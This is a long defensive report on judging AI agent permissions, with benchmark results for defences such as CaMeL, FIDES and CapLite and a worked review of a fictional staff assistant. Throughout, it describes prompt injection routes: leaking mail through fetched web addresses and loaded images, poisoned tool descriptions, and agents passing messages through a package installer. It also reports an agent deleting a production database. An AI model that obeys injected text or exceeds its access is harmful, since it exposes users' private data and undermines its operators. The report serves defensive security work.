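Some rules may also be too pessimistic. The analysis of the staff assistant depends on the rule that outside text makes an agent steerable. If that rule were false, none of the eight subsets could leak. Models have become much harder to steer. In July 2026, Trajectory Labs ran a test commissioned by Anthropic, trying 72 prompt injection scenarios against coding agents. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 with Anthropic's automatic checks switched on.

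Zero successes in 720 attempts is an impressive result, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.4%, at 95% confidence, if the attempts were independent. The attempts came from only 72 scenarios, and if repeats of a scenario tend to succeed or fail together, the limit is nearer 4%. An attacker can also choose a scenario that wasn't tested. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison asks for more independent confirmation and suggests an attack that the checks might miss. In that attack, a software package's instructions tell the agent to download model files with a second package that steals data. The staff assistant isn't a coding agent and may lack those checks. A reviewer could reasonably keep the rule but treat a leak as much less likely with a model that has passed such a test.

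### When the test flags almost every agent

Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov (2026) assessed 100 widely used agents in *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*, a survey for the security company Adversa AI, and found the trifecta in 98. Checking for the trifecta is therefore little help in deciding which agents to review first. The check gives a reviewer an average of 0.14 bits of information about each agent, compared with one bit for a yes-or-no test that splits agents evenly.

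Part of the problem may be the definition of the third ingredient, which Neelou and colleagues describe in one place as "outbound action" and in another as the ability to execute tools. Without `fetch_page`, the staff assistant would still have the trifecta under the second definition, because it executes two tools, reads private data and receives outside text. But under the seven rules it can't leak, because neither tool sends anything out. A survey that counted only real outward channels might have cleared more agents, though probably not most of them, since so many products can open web pages or send messages.

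If a test correctly finds that nearly every agent can leak, the firm has learned something about its agents as a group but needs other information to rank them. Neelou and colleagues ask whether an agent executes tools and whether a sandbox contains those tools. They report that tool execution explains 76% of the variation in how much damage a compromised agent could do. But they calculate this damage as a score from their own list of factors, so the 76% describes their scoring system, not observed losses.

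Besides showing whether a set of tools is unsafe, the closure shows which tools are responsible and what each one contributes. For the staff assistant, `fetch_page` is in both minimal unsafe sets, so it is the obvious place to start when deciding how to break them. The closure doesn't measure how bad a leak would be, because it counts both the canteen's unpublished menus and an executive's mailbox simply as private data.

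## When a permission category can be relied on

A reviewer learns more from a closure than from a label, but someone has to write the closure's rules and keep them up to date. A firm with forty agent requests to review will still want some categories it can trust without working through every case. Whether it can trust a category depends on what the category is supposed to guarantee and what enforces it.

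### The case for coarse categories

Coarse categories are quick to apply. A reviewer can easily confirm that a mail token lacks permission to send, but working out everything an agent could cause takes much longer. Some categories are also easy to understand. Most Android users in a 2012 survey did badly on questions about permissions, but most knew that permission to read text messages did not let an app send them.

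Coarse categories also provide defaults for cases nobody has examined. An MCP client constantly encounters unfamiliar tools, and four cautious default values are enough for it to treat them all as risky. A scheme with forty fields would leave more empty fields to interpret.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) argues that a rule is a useful filter if its enforcement never lets a forbidden action through, even if it also stops many harmless ones. The firm can let everything that passes go ahead, and people need to review only what the rule stopped.

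### What finer permissions cost

Making permissions more specific can multiply the number of categories needed. In role-based access control, an administrator assigns permissions to roles and roles to people. If a firm wants its roles to reflect ten departments, five regions and four levels of seniority, it could need 10 × 5 × 4 = 200 roles. One more yes-or-no distinction, such as whether someone is a contractor, would double that to 400. Security engineers call this role explosion.

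Each extra role is another chance to make a mistake. Microsoft itself created the ten misleadingly named Azure roles that Token Security found.

*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) compares tailored and fixed policies for agents on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with an attacker's instructions planted in some of the data. The tailored policies come from Progent, a defence in which the agent's own model writes a policy for each request and updates it after each tool call. The paper's own defence, also called CapLite, applies the same rules to every task. It sorts tools into reads and writes by the verbs in their names and descriptions, and allows a write only if the user's request states the recipient, amount or object that the write affects.

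| Defence | Successful attacks out of 13,935 | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,322 | 59.4% |
| Policy written for each request (Progent) | 676 | 43.8% |
| Fixed rules (CapLite) | 0 | 28.1% |

The tailored policies let some attacks through and interfered with legitimate work. The fixed rules stopped every attack, but the agents completed fewer than half as many tasks as with no defence. Xu and colleagues attribute most of that loss to poor planning by the models, most of which were small enough to run on a single computer. Larger models did not write safer policies. Within one family of models, the success rate of attacks under Progent rose from 3.0% to 14.2% as the models grew, because the larger ones were more likely to follow injected instructions. The experiment doesn't show how well a human expert's policies would have worked.

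CapLite's rules also check the destination of every read, because fetching an attacker's address is itself an effect. CapLite's success therefore doesn't show that "read-only" is a reliable category. Under the same rules, the staff assistant could use `fetch_page` to open only addresses that the employee had typed.

### Three tests for a category

No standards body has published the following tests. They are a synthesis of the ways that labels have failed in the cases above. A category can carry weight in a review if:

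1. Something outside the agent enforces it.
2. It names an outcome or a flow of data, rather than an operation.
3. It still holds when someone adds other tools.

The third test is the hardest to pass. Let *A* be the agent's current tools, *B* any tools that someone might add, and *h* the harm that the category is supposed to rule out. Reviewing the current tools can show that *h* is not in cl(*A*), but the category passes only if

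*h* ∉ cl(*A* ∪ *B*) for every *B*.

Removing tools is not a concern, since every subset of a safe set of tools is safe. To meet this condition, a mechanism has to remove something the harm requires throughout the deployment. If the staff assistant has no outward channel only because it lacks `fetch_page`, the next tool could supply one. A firewall that blocks outside connections from every tool, including future ones, prevents a new tool from opening a channel through the network.

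| Category | Enforced outside the agent? | Names an outcome or flow? | Holds when tools are added? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Yes with a restricted token, no with an MCP hint | No, it names an operation | No, another tool can send out what the first one read |
| Internal | Partly, since a login can limit who uses the agent | No, it names users, a place or a grade of data | No, a web tool brings in outsiders' text |
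| No outbound network access | Yes, with a firewall or sandbox | Yes, though it covers only one route out | Only if every new tool is behind the same block |
| Never reads outside text | Only if software controls every source | Yes, a flow into the agent | Only if the software also controls new sources |

"Read-only" is more reliable when a reviewer rewrites it as an outcome, such as "Nothing this agent can reach is able to change the mailbox." That statement passes all three tests if the mail service rejects changes from every credential the agent could obtain, but it does not cover disclosure of the mailbox's contents.

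An agent that "never reads outside text" would be safe from prompt injection by outsiders, but reviewers can confirm that an agent fits this category only if they know who can write to each source it reads. The staff assistant doesn't qualify because it reads employees' email, and anyone can email an employee. An assistant that reads only the wiki might qualify, but it would stop qualifying if an employee pasted a customer's message into a wiki page.

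### How data leaves through an approved destination

A complete network block is a strong limit, but an agent that can't contact anything is of little use for most office work. Firms therefore approve a list of destinations, and data can leave through any of them.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a version of the attack through GitHub's MCP server in which the agent posts private information as a public comment. All of this traffic goes to GitHub, which the firewall has to allow for the agent to work there.

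OpenAI's package service and the Copilot Cowork user's own inbox were approved destinations too, and both led on to the internet.

A list of destinations doesn't specify who can read what is sent there, and the harm in the GitHub attack depends on that. A better rule would be that text from a private repository never reaches anyone who can't open that repository. To enforce it, software would have to track where the text in each comment came from.

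### Hints and contracts

The Model Context Protocol maintainers distinguish between a hint, which informs a decision, and a contract, which enforces one. They argue that anyone proposing an annotation that is valuable only when true is really asking for a contract, which belongs in the authorisation system, the connection or the software that runs the tool. A good hint remains useful even if some servers get it wrong. The display title is a good hint because a bad title is merely confusing.

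`readOnlyHint` does not fit neatly into the distinction between a hint and a contract. The maintainers give skipping a confirmation prompt as an example of its use, and they accept that this makes sense only if the client believes the hint. A client that skips the prompt is therefore using the hint as a contract. To use it as a hint, the client would combine it with other evidence and rely on a sandbox or network control for the guarantee. The protocol's security group takes a similar view of enforcement, and Model Context Protocol documentation names interceptors, components that can inspect messages between client and server, as the main place for it.

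In March 2026 the maintainers counted five open proposals for new annotations or related features, including `secretHint`, `trustedHint` and `unsafeOutputHint`. GitHub and OpenAI wrote one of the more developed drafts, on trust and sensitivity, after finding gaps while running MCP in production. It would let a server mark the *data* it returns as sensitive or untrusted. A client could then refuse to pass private data to an open-world tool.

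A month later, Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* set up a group to discuss this draft and three others. One of the others would let a server describe a particular call before the client makes it. The group can only make recommendations, and its charter leaves open whether MCP should have a few well-defined hints or a richer vocabulary. The maintainers report that developers of autonomous agents tend to see confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes, while large companies want more annotations.

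### Whether richer labels repair the fault

More detailed labels from a dishonest server are no more reliable than `readOnlyHint`. Detailed labels from an honest server could help, especially if they describe data. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. When a medical appointment clashes with a work meeting, the agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in an email to colleagues, even though there is no attacker and every tool works as intended.

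Doshi and colleagues want MCP to require three labels for each tool: what it can do, how confidential its data is, and whether to trust its output. A program outside the agent would block data marked private from reaching `send_email` unless the user agreed. They tested this on a formal model of the agent, using software that tried every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. The software found leaks only when the rules were absent.

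Their first label has values such as "read-only" and "read-write", so by itself it would repeat the original fault. The other two are more useful because they can follow the data from one tool to the next. But whoever assigns them can still make familiar mistakes:

- GitHub's MCP server can now label its results. It marks anything from a private repository as private and *trusted*. If the internal ticket in the Zenity Labs attack had been in a private repository, the server would have labelled the attacker's text as trusted. This is the same mistake as assuming that "internal" text comes from insiders.
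- Microsoft added data labels to its Agent Framework, a kit for building agents, in May 2026. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), the framework treats the output of a tool that a developer forgot to label as trusted and public. MCP's defaults assume the worst, and these assume the best. Microsoft lists this as a limitation and has asked developers whether to change it.
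- Microsoft also suggests building rules from the existing MCP hints. A read-only tool with `openWorldHint` set to false could always run, and one with it set to true could run only if its arguments were public. This would stop the staff assistant from putting mail into a web address, provided the supplier had marked `fetch_page` as open-world. A supplier who followed OpenAI's narrower definition might not have done so, and the rule would then allow every fetch.

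### Tracking where data came from

Information-flow control enforces rules about data instead of tools. Software outside the model labels everything the agent takes in, copies those labels to anything derived from it, and checks them before each tool call.

An integrity label records whether data is trusted, and a confidentiality label records who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result is untrusted if any of the sources is untrusted, and only people who may read all the sources may read the result.

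For example, Microsoft imagines an agent that answers Alex's email. Priya has sent Alex early sales figures, and Marco, who isn't supposed to know them, has asked about sales. A reply based on both messages has the permitted readers

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex},

so the agent can't send it to Marco without approval. If Priya had copied Marco in, the agent could have replied unaided. Unlike a check for the lethal trifecta, this also catches honest mistakes.

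Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use two basic rules:

1. The agent may take a consequential action only if no untrusted data influenced it.
2. The agent may send data to a set of recipients *R* only if *R* ⊆ *S*, where *S* is the set of people allowed to read that data.

These rules are strict because anything a language model reads can influence what it does afterward. Once an agent has read one email from outside, the software has to treat all of the agent's later decisions as untrusted. Most work in this field is therefore about keeping outside text away from the model that makes decisions.

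### CaMeL: write the plan before reading anything

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) divides the work between two models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works:

1. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program that carries it out.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. If the program needs something from outside text, such as an address in an email, the interpreter gives the text to a second model. This model has no tools and only returns the value.
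4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tags and allows or refuses the call.

An instruction hidden in an email can't add a step, because the program is already written, but it can still change a value. For example, if the program looks up Bob's address in a chat channel, an attacker could post a false one there. The tags are meant to deal with this by letting a policy block messages to addresses from untrusted sources.

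Someone has to write these policies for each tool. *SPA* (2026) points out that rich policies can express more than a simple comparison of labels, but that the guarantee then depends on every policy being correct and complete.

Writing the program first also allows Nikolaou and colleagues' software to check all of it before any tool runs. For example, the software could reject a plan that disconnects a computer from the network without first obtaining approval. It approximates loops to keep the check manageable, so it may also reject some safe plans.

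### FIDES: hide untrusted text until someone needs it

FIDES, from Microsoft, lets its planning model choose one step at a time. When a tool returns untrusted data, the software stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool or ask a second model, which has no tools, to summarise it. The planner can also read the contents itself, but everything it does afterwards counts as untrusted.

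Suppose an employee types the address of a customer's website and asks the staff assistant for a summary of the site and the customer's recent complaints. The software lets `fetch_page` open the address because the decision depends only on the employee's request. The page and the emails go into variables, and the second model summarises them. An attacker's instruction in an email reaches only that model, which could write a misleading summary but can't open a web page. If the planner read the email, the software would block or ask for approval of any later fetch that could leak the emails.

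FIDES doesn't check answers to the user by default because Costa and colleagues treat them as harmless, so a firm whose chat window loads images would have to add a check. FIDES also controls only direct flows of data, so an outsider who can see which tools the agent calls might still learn a little from its choices.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. With no defence, 152 attacks succeeded. With FIDES and its rules switched on, none did. An ordinary agent with the same rules also stopped every attack, so the benefit of hiding text in variables shows in the tasks completed:

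| Tasks | No rules, ordinary agent | Rules, ordinary agent | Rules, FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Some of the failures came from GPT-4o's mistakes with variables. Using OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, raised FIDES's score on travel from 41% to 68%. Other failures occurred by design, because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, such as to pay a bill, and the first rule forbids this. The agent has to choose its next step from what it reads in about 44% of banking tasks and 43% of messaging tasks, compared with 5% of office tasks. A firm can therefore expect these rules to block a much larger share of tasks in some kinds of work than in others.

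### Security gained and tasks lost in 2026

Even stronger models complete fewer tasks when CaMeL enforces its policies. *Language-Based Agent Control* tested CaMeL on AgentDojo's 21 messaging tasks with four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.4. CaMeL completed 13 to 17 tasks with its policies off but only 4 to 6 with them on. The models could evidently write working programs, so the policies caused most of the failures in the second case. A rival system presented in the same paper completed 8 to 10 tasks with policies on.

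On the small models that Xu and colleagues tested, CaMeL allowed only 20 of 13,935 attacks, but it completed 24.9% of ordinary tasks and used more than three times as much text as an undefended agent. With one model, 68% of CaMeL's programs failed to run.

The security that policies add has become harder to measure, because newer models resist the benchmark's attacks without them. All the models in *Language-Based Agent Control* resisted all 105 attacks without policies. The researchers therefore simulated the worst case on their own system by making its helper agents obey the attacker. Without policies, the system resisted between 425 and 621 of 735 attacks, depending on the model. With policies, it resisted all 735, but completed 294 to 351 tasks under attack instead of 494 to 558. Whether the added security is worth the lost tasks depends on how likely a determined attacker is to fool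 the model, which these figures don't measure.

Some weaker defences let agents complete many more tasks. In a small test with newly written attacks, *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports that 17.5% succeeded with no defence and 2.5% with CaMeL, which completed 27.5% of tasks. Another defence let 7.5% of attacks through but completed 90% of tasks. Judging by the percentages, the test used about 40 attacks, in which case only two more succeeded against this defence than against CaMeL. A firm might reasonably choose the weaker defence for an agent that handles restaurant bookings and CaMeL for one that handles payroll.

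Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to protect. A policy can be applied to "send email to this address", but a click at a point on the screen might do anything. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL for such agents and kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. The planner writes a program with a branch for each situation it predicts. An attacker can't add a branch but can trick the agent into choosing a bad one, for example with an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice.

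Comparisons with undefended agents may exaggerate how much defenses reduce an agent's usefulness. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that real products usually ask a person before a consequential action, whereas benchmarks let an undefended agent act freely. If the rules send blocked actions to a person, a block leads to a prompt instead of a failed task. Basic information-flow control reduced the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of tasks completed.

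Their own agent, which takes the rules into account when planning, needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than earlier designs. It can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of data. If an email contains a ten-item to-do list, the user approves the email once instead of ten separate actions. That should reduce prompt fatigue, but one careless approval covers all ten actions. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, assumed that the user would approve every blocked action in a successful task, so they didn't test whether people would notice a bad one.

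*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that one untrusted page restricts everything an agent does afterwards. The agent can read the page in a temporary copy of the session, which returns only an answer from a fixed list and is then deleted, so the main session stays unrestricted. The agent completed 64% to 91% of tasks, and none of 1,320 attempted attacks succeeded, although some of the tests were the researchers' own. An attacker could still make the copy return a wrong answer from the list. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) lists safe ways to relax labels among the field's open needs.

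Labels can also get lost, for example when an agent paraphrases an untrusted page, saves the result to memory and acts on it in a later session. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai and Wen, 2026) presents a tracker for such cases, which detected far more of these flows than a tracker modelled on FIDES. The new tracker works on records after the event, so it can help investigate a leak but can't stop one.

By mid-2026 these methods had reached products, but only as options. FIDES was an experimental feature of Microsoft's Agent Framework. GitHub's Copilot command-line agent had an experimental setting that covered some of the GitHub server's tools and no other MCP servers. To connect a new server through Microsoft's open-source gateway, a developer had to describe the structure of each tool's results, write a function that passes labels along, and write or choose a policy. That was up to three tasks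 per tool, or 120 for a server with 40 tools.

A rule such as "private mail never reaches the open web" can pass all three tests if information-flow software enforces it. It passes the third only if the software blocks unlabelled tools from handling private data, which Microsoft's framework doesn't do by default. The rule would restrict the staff assistant only slightly. The assistant could still search mail, read the wiki and open addresses that employees type, but it would need approval to follow a link in a customer's email.

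## How to review a deployment by capability and composition

To look past the staff assistant's labels, a reviewer has to find out what the assistant can reach, which losses would matter to the firm, and which combinations of tools could cause them. The steps below draw on several published methods. Nobody has tested the whole sequence with working reviewers, so the case for it depends on what reviewers find at each step.

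### List what the agent can use

The list covers tools, credentials, data sources and any secrets the agent might come across. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there. The reviewer also needs to know whose account each tool uses. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, from the security non-profit OWASP, gives the example of a tool that is meant to read one user's documents but logs in with an account that can open everyone's.

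The list should also include components that people don't usually call tools, such as the program that displays the agent's answers and the machine its tools run on. The reviewer might spend a morning with the project team and run a few harmless trials, such as trying to open a page on the firm's intranet with `fetch_page`.

| Item | On the form | What the reviewer finds |
|---|---|---|
| `search_mail` | Read-only | The token can't send or delete mail. It can search the employee's whole mailbox, including password-reset links. |
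| `read_wiki` | Read-only | The tool uses one shared account that can open every page, including the personnel department's. |
| `fetch_page` | Read-only | The tool runs on a server inside the firm's network, so it can open intranet pages as well as public ones. |
| Chat window | Not listed | It loads images from any website automatically. |
| Memory | Not listed | There is none. Each conversation starts empty. |

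The form was accurate about all three tools, and it would have stayed accurate however much the wiki account could open.

### Decide which losses matter

A reviewer who starts from known attacks will tend to leave out accidents. Doshi and colleagues start from losses instead. They use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from aviation and other high-risk industries for finding harm that comes from the way parts of a system interact, even when every part works. They apply it to their calendar agent, the one that mentioned a user's medical appointment to colleagues:

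1. List everyone with a stake in the agent. Here that means the user and the other people invited to the user's events.
2. List what each of them values, and turn each value into a loss. The user values privacy, so one loss is the release of private information. The others value prompt news, so another loss is hearing late that a meeting has moved.
3. Work out what the agent could do to cause each loss, such as putting private details in an email.
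4. Pick the losses worth preventing and write a requirement for each.

The staff assistant's stakeholders include customers, who never use it but whose letters sit in the mailboxes. Following these steps, the reviewer settles on three losses:

- Someone sees mail or internal pages that they aren't entitled to see.
- An employee acts on false information, for example by paying the wrong bank account.
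- A web request changes something, for example by approving an expense claim.

The original review checked only whether a tool could write data. That check is relevant to the third loss, but the review missed the loss because `fetch_page` counts as read-only.

### Write rules that software can check

A requirement such as "leave private details out of emails" relies on the model's judgment. Doshi and colleagues restate it as a rule that a program can enforce: no call to `send_email` may include data that is private from the recipient. To keep attendees promptly informed, another rule requires one email to every attendee directly after each change to an event. They sort such rules into four tiers.

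| Tier | What the software does | Example for the calendar agent |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Refuses the action | Private data never flows into `send_email` |
| Mustlist | Requires the action | Each attendee gets an email after a change |
| Allowlist | Permits it without asking | The first such email to each attendee |
| Confirmation | Asks the user | Whether to include private information |

The mustlist covers harm from something an agent fails to do, which a closure can't represent because it tracks only what the agent can reach.

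Two of the paper's suggestions show how easily such rules go wrong. One is a cautious policy that blocks all email once the agent has listed the user's events. If the agent has to list events to find a clash, it could never send the emails the mustlist requires. The other is to skip confirmation for internal messages, although the medical appointment leaked in an email to colleagues. The blocklist might still have caught that leak, but only if the appointment had the right label.

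### Work out what the combinations reach

The reviewer can now compute the closure. In the earlier calculation each of the staff assistant's tools was safe alone, but that calculation left out three facts in the inventory:

- `search_mail` can leak mail by itself, through the images that the chat window loads.
- `fetch_page` can leak intranet pages by itself, since it can read them, read an attacker's page and contact the attacker's server.
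- `read_wiki` can disclose personnel records with no attacker involved. An employee only has to ask about a page that the shared account can open and the employee can't.

Seven of the eight subsets are therefore unsafe, all except the empty one. The firm makes three repairs that barely affect employees. It stops the chat window from loading outside images, moves `fetch_page` to a machine that can't reach the intranet, and makes `read_wiki` use the employee's own login. These repairs leave the two unsafe pairs from the earlier calculation, `search_mail` with `fetch_page` and `read_wiki` with `fetch_page`.

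The label "private data" understates the risk of an assistant that can both read an employee's mailbox and send data out. An attacker could request a password reset in the employee's name, have the assistant send out the link when it arrives, and use it to take over the employee's other accounts.

The closure ignores the order of steps, so it treats an assistant that opens a web page and then reads mail the same as one that reads mail first. Alloy, the checker that Doshi and colleagues used, tracks the order, so it can distinguish the two. But it would miss a leak that needed more steps than its fixed limit, and someone must first describe the agent's tools and rules in Alloy's formal language. For most reviews, the closure is the easier place to start. A step-by-step check becomes worthwhile when the proposed safeguard depends on order.

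### Use the Rule of Two to find where to cut

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a quick way to see which link to break. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- [A] It processes untrustworthy input.
- [B] It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It changes state or communicates externally.

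An agent that needs all three should run only if a person approves its actions or the firm has some other reliable check. The staff assistant has all three, because [C] includes sending data out through web requests. The rule resembles the lethal trifecta, but it also covers attacks that alter or delete things.

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule but objected to Meta's diagram, which marked every pair of properties as "safe", because an attacker who steers an agent with [A] and [C] can still do damage, even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that [B] covers any sensitive system, so an agent without it can change only things that don't matter. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but a reviewer then has to know which systems are sensitive before applying the rule, which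 takes much the same work as listing losses.

The rule also passes some agents that cause serious harm. PocketOS's agent had access to important systems and could change them, but no attacker had written anything it read, so it had only [B] and [C]. It still deleted the database. Meta says the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. Meta also treats misinformation in an answer as a lower-consequence outcome, but a false answer could lead an employee to send money to an attacker's bank account.

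### Four ways to change the staff assistant

After the three repairs, the reviewer compares four changes that might stop the remaining leaks.

| Change | Does it break both unsafe pairs? | What employees lose |
|---|---|---|
| Remove `fetch_page` | Yes | All web access through the assistant |
| Open only addresses the employee has typed | Yes, apart from a very narrow channel | The assistant can't follow links or search the web for itself |
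| Split mail and web into two sessions | Yes, while nothing private passes to the web session | Answers that combine both sources in one conversation |
| Ask for confirmation before each fetch | No, it relies on the employee's attention | Time, and patience with prompts |

Removing `fetch_page` is the easiest option to enforce and explain. But employees who want a customer's website summarised may then paste private mail into a public chatbot, where the firm can't see it. Before removing the tool, the reviewer should ask how often employees use it.

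A deployment can restrict destinations with a list of approved sites or a rule about who supplies the address. The weakness of a list is that some approved sites let outsiders read what visitors send. For a travel assistant, Meta suggests allowing only addresses that come from trusted sources, never ones the agent has constructed. For the staff assistant, the client software would record each address the employee types and refuse to fetch any other.

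An attacker could still learn a little from which addresses the assistant opens and in what order. Suppose the employee types three addresses and the software opens each at most once. The assistant could open none, one, two or three of them, which gives

1 + 3 + 6 + 6 = 16 possible patterns, or log₂ 16 = 4 bits.

That is less than one letter of a password, and the attacker would have to watch all three sites to get it. Timing could carry slightly more.

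Splitting the work between two sessions gives one `search_mail` and `read_wiki` and the other only `fetch_page`. Both sets are safe under the closure's rules. "No shared data" must cover memory, saved files and any common service. OpenAI's supposedly separate agents, for example, found a way to exchange messages through a package installer. Employees can also break the separation by copying text between sessions. Pasting a customer's email into the web session gives an attacker something to steal. Pasting a web page into the mail session is fairly harmless because that session can't send anything out.

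Meta describes a one-way switch that allows both kinds of work in a single session. The agent starts with web access and no private data, then permanently loses its ability to communicate before it accesses internal systems. The assistant could answer the employee's original question by reading the customer's website, making the switch, and then searching mail and the wiki. It couldn't search mail first to find out which website to read. Software has to enforce the switch, because an attacker's page could cause the model to ignore it.

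Confirmation is the weakest of the four. In Anthropic's experiment with coding testers, only 13.6% refused a dangerous command. If the firm's employees refused leaking requests at the same rate, about 86 of every 100 would get through. Employees might be better or worse at judging web addresses than the testers were at judging commands, but a long address full of encoded text is hard for anyone to judge.

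The reviewer chooses to limit the web tool to addresses that employees type. Employees keep most of the tool's value, and the limit works even if they don't notice an attack. It also stops the assistant from opening an approval link that it finds in an email, which prevents most of the third loss, though an employee could still type such a link.

None of the four changes fully prevents false information, because even an assistant with only `search_mail` reads emails from strangers. The firm handles that outside the agent by requiring staff to phone a supplier on a known number before paying a new account.

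### The entry that replaces "read-only, internal, low risk"

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What the assistant can do | Read the employee's mailbox and the wiki pages that employee may open. Open public web addresses that the employee types. |
| Losses considered | Disclosure of private information, action on false information, unwanted changes through web requests |
| Dangerous combinations | `search_mail` or `read_wiki` with a web tool that can open any address |
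| Limits and what enforces them | Typed addresses only (client software). No outside images (chat window). No intranet access (firewall). No sending or deleting (mail service). Employee's own login (wiki). |
| Trials | The assistant failed to open an untyped address, an intranet page and an outside image. |
| Remaining risk | An attacker's email could make the assistant compose an address from private data and ask the employee to paste it. Answers may repeat false claims. |
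| Severity and likelihood | High severity for a mailbox leak. Low likelihood, since it needs both a steered model and an employee who pastes the address. |
| Decision and owner | Approved for the pilot. The head of customer service accepts the remaining risk. The security team reads the address log weekly. |
| Review again | After any change in the list below, or in six months |

The entry is longer than the old one but still fits on a page. Someone who disagrees with it can point to a particular line. Nobody could argue with "read-only" because the label was true.

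### What should trigger a new review

The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes a hypothetical procurement agent whose owners assess its permissions only when they first deploy it. Other agents come to trust it, and an attacker who takes over one of its minor tools gains its power to alter contracts and approve payments. Any deployment can develop the same problem if its approval never expires.

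| Change | What the reviewer repeats |
|---|---|
| A new tool, or a new version or description of an old one | The tool's effects, then the closure |
| A new credential or a wider scope | The trial of what the credential can do |
| A new data source | Who can write to it, and who may read it |
| A new model | Tests of what the agent can achieve and what it attempts |
| A new audience or display program | Who sees the answers, and what displaying them sends out |

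Tool descriptions are on the list because an agent reads them. CrowdStrike's *How Agentic Tool Chain Attacks Threaten AI Agent Security* gives the example of a malicious tool whose description contains an instruction to copy an attacker into every email. The agent follows that instruction when it uses the firm's legitimate email tool, even if it never calls the malicious one.

Software can record a fingerprint of each tool's description and suspend the tool if the description changes. That doesn't help when a supplier alters the program but leaves the description unchanged. In CrowdStrike's other example, an update makes a clean `fetch_data` tool start sending data out. The firm needs limits outside the tool for that case.

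A registry can catch new tools before agents use them. In the most advanced stage of AWS guidance on managing tools, a new tool must pass several checks before any agent can call it. A firm could add another check that recomputes the closure of every agent that would receive the tool. Without it, the firm would be automating the approval of individual tools without checking how each one combines with an agent's other tools.

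### A shared register for many agents

A firm with forty agents shouldn't have to assess each one's risks from scratch. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, call customised reviews of every agent "unsustainable in the long run". They propose the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework, which two of them developed at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency.

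The framework divides what agents do into 13 capabilities, such as internet access, code execution and business transactions. A central team keeps a register of the risks that each capability brings and the controls for each risk. Developers declare their agent's capabilities and look up the risks. Some risks apply to every agent because they come from an agent's components and design. Developers rate each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, and must address those that reach the firm's thresholds on both.

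For an imaginary research agent, this procedure cut 38 possible risks to 10, with 17 controls. For an imaginary coding agent, it cut 48 to 25. Part of that difference comes from the coding agent's lower likelihood threshold.

The thresholds can discard the wrong risks. The research agent's thresholds were 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, so they would discard a catastrophic risk rated 5 for impact and 3 for likelihood but keep a risk rated 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood. The risk matrix has the same flaw. A firm could avoid it by keeping every risk with the highest impact rating, however unlikely it seems.

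Combinations of capabilities are a larger gap. Khoo and colleagues mention the risks they create, but only as an example of what may remain after a team has applied its controls. For the staff assistant, the register would include prompt injection through websites. Its suggested controls are filtering input and using a structured search service, but neither stops the assistant from leaking emails by putting their contents in a web address it requests.

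The central team could fill the gap by adding combinations of capabilities to the register. Thirteen capabilities make only 78 pairs and 286 sets of three, and many of those would need no entry. The team would do this work once, and developers would look up the results, as they already do for single capabilities.

### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance has started to ask for analysis of combinations, but it still uses categories. On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance from six agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In the version on its site, the Australian Cyber Security Centre states that "traditional component-level analysis is insufficient" because security problems often come from interactions between components. The agencies recommend STPA and its security extension, STPA-Sec.

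The same document tells organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". A strict reading would rule out any assistant that searches employees' mail. But a project team could read it loosely and label a task low risk without doing the analysis needed to know that. The agencies also recommend classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, which is a better basis for judging risk than whether the agent reads or writes. They suggest human approval before network egress (traffic that leaves the organisation), which for `fetch_page` would mean an approval prompt for every web page.

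In December 2025, OWASP (2025) published its 2026 list of the ten main security risks for agents. One entry, tool misuse, covers tools that together produce an outcome no single tool had authority to deliver, according to *OWASP ASI02 Explained*, a summary by the security company Zealynx. *OWASP ASI02*, by another vendor, Galileo, adds that the entry's attack patterns include an internal query that leads to external exfiltration, which describes the staff assistant well. OWASP's older guidance on excessive agency looked mainly at whether each tool had more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needed.

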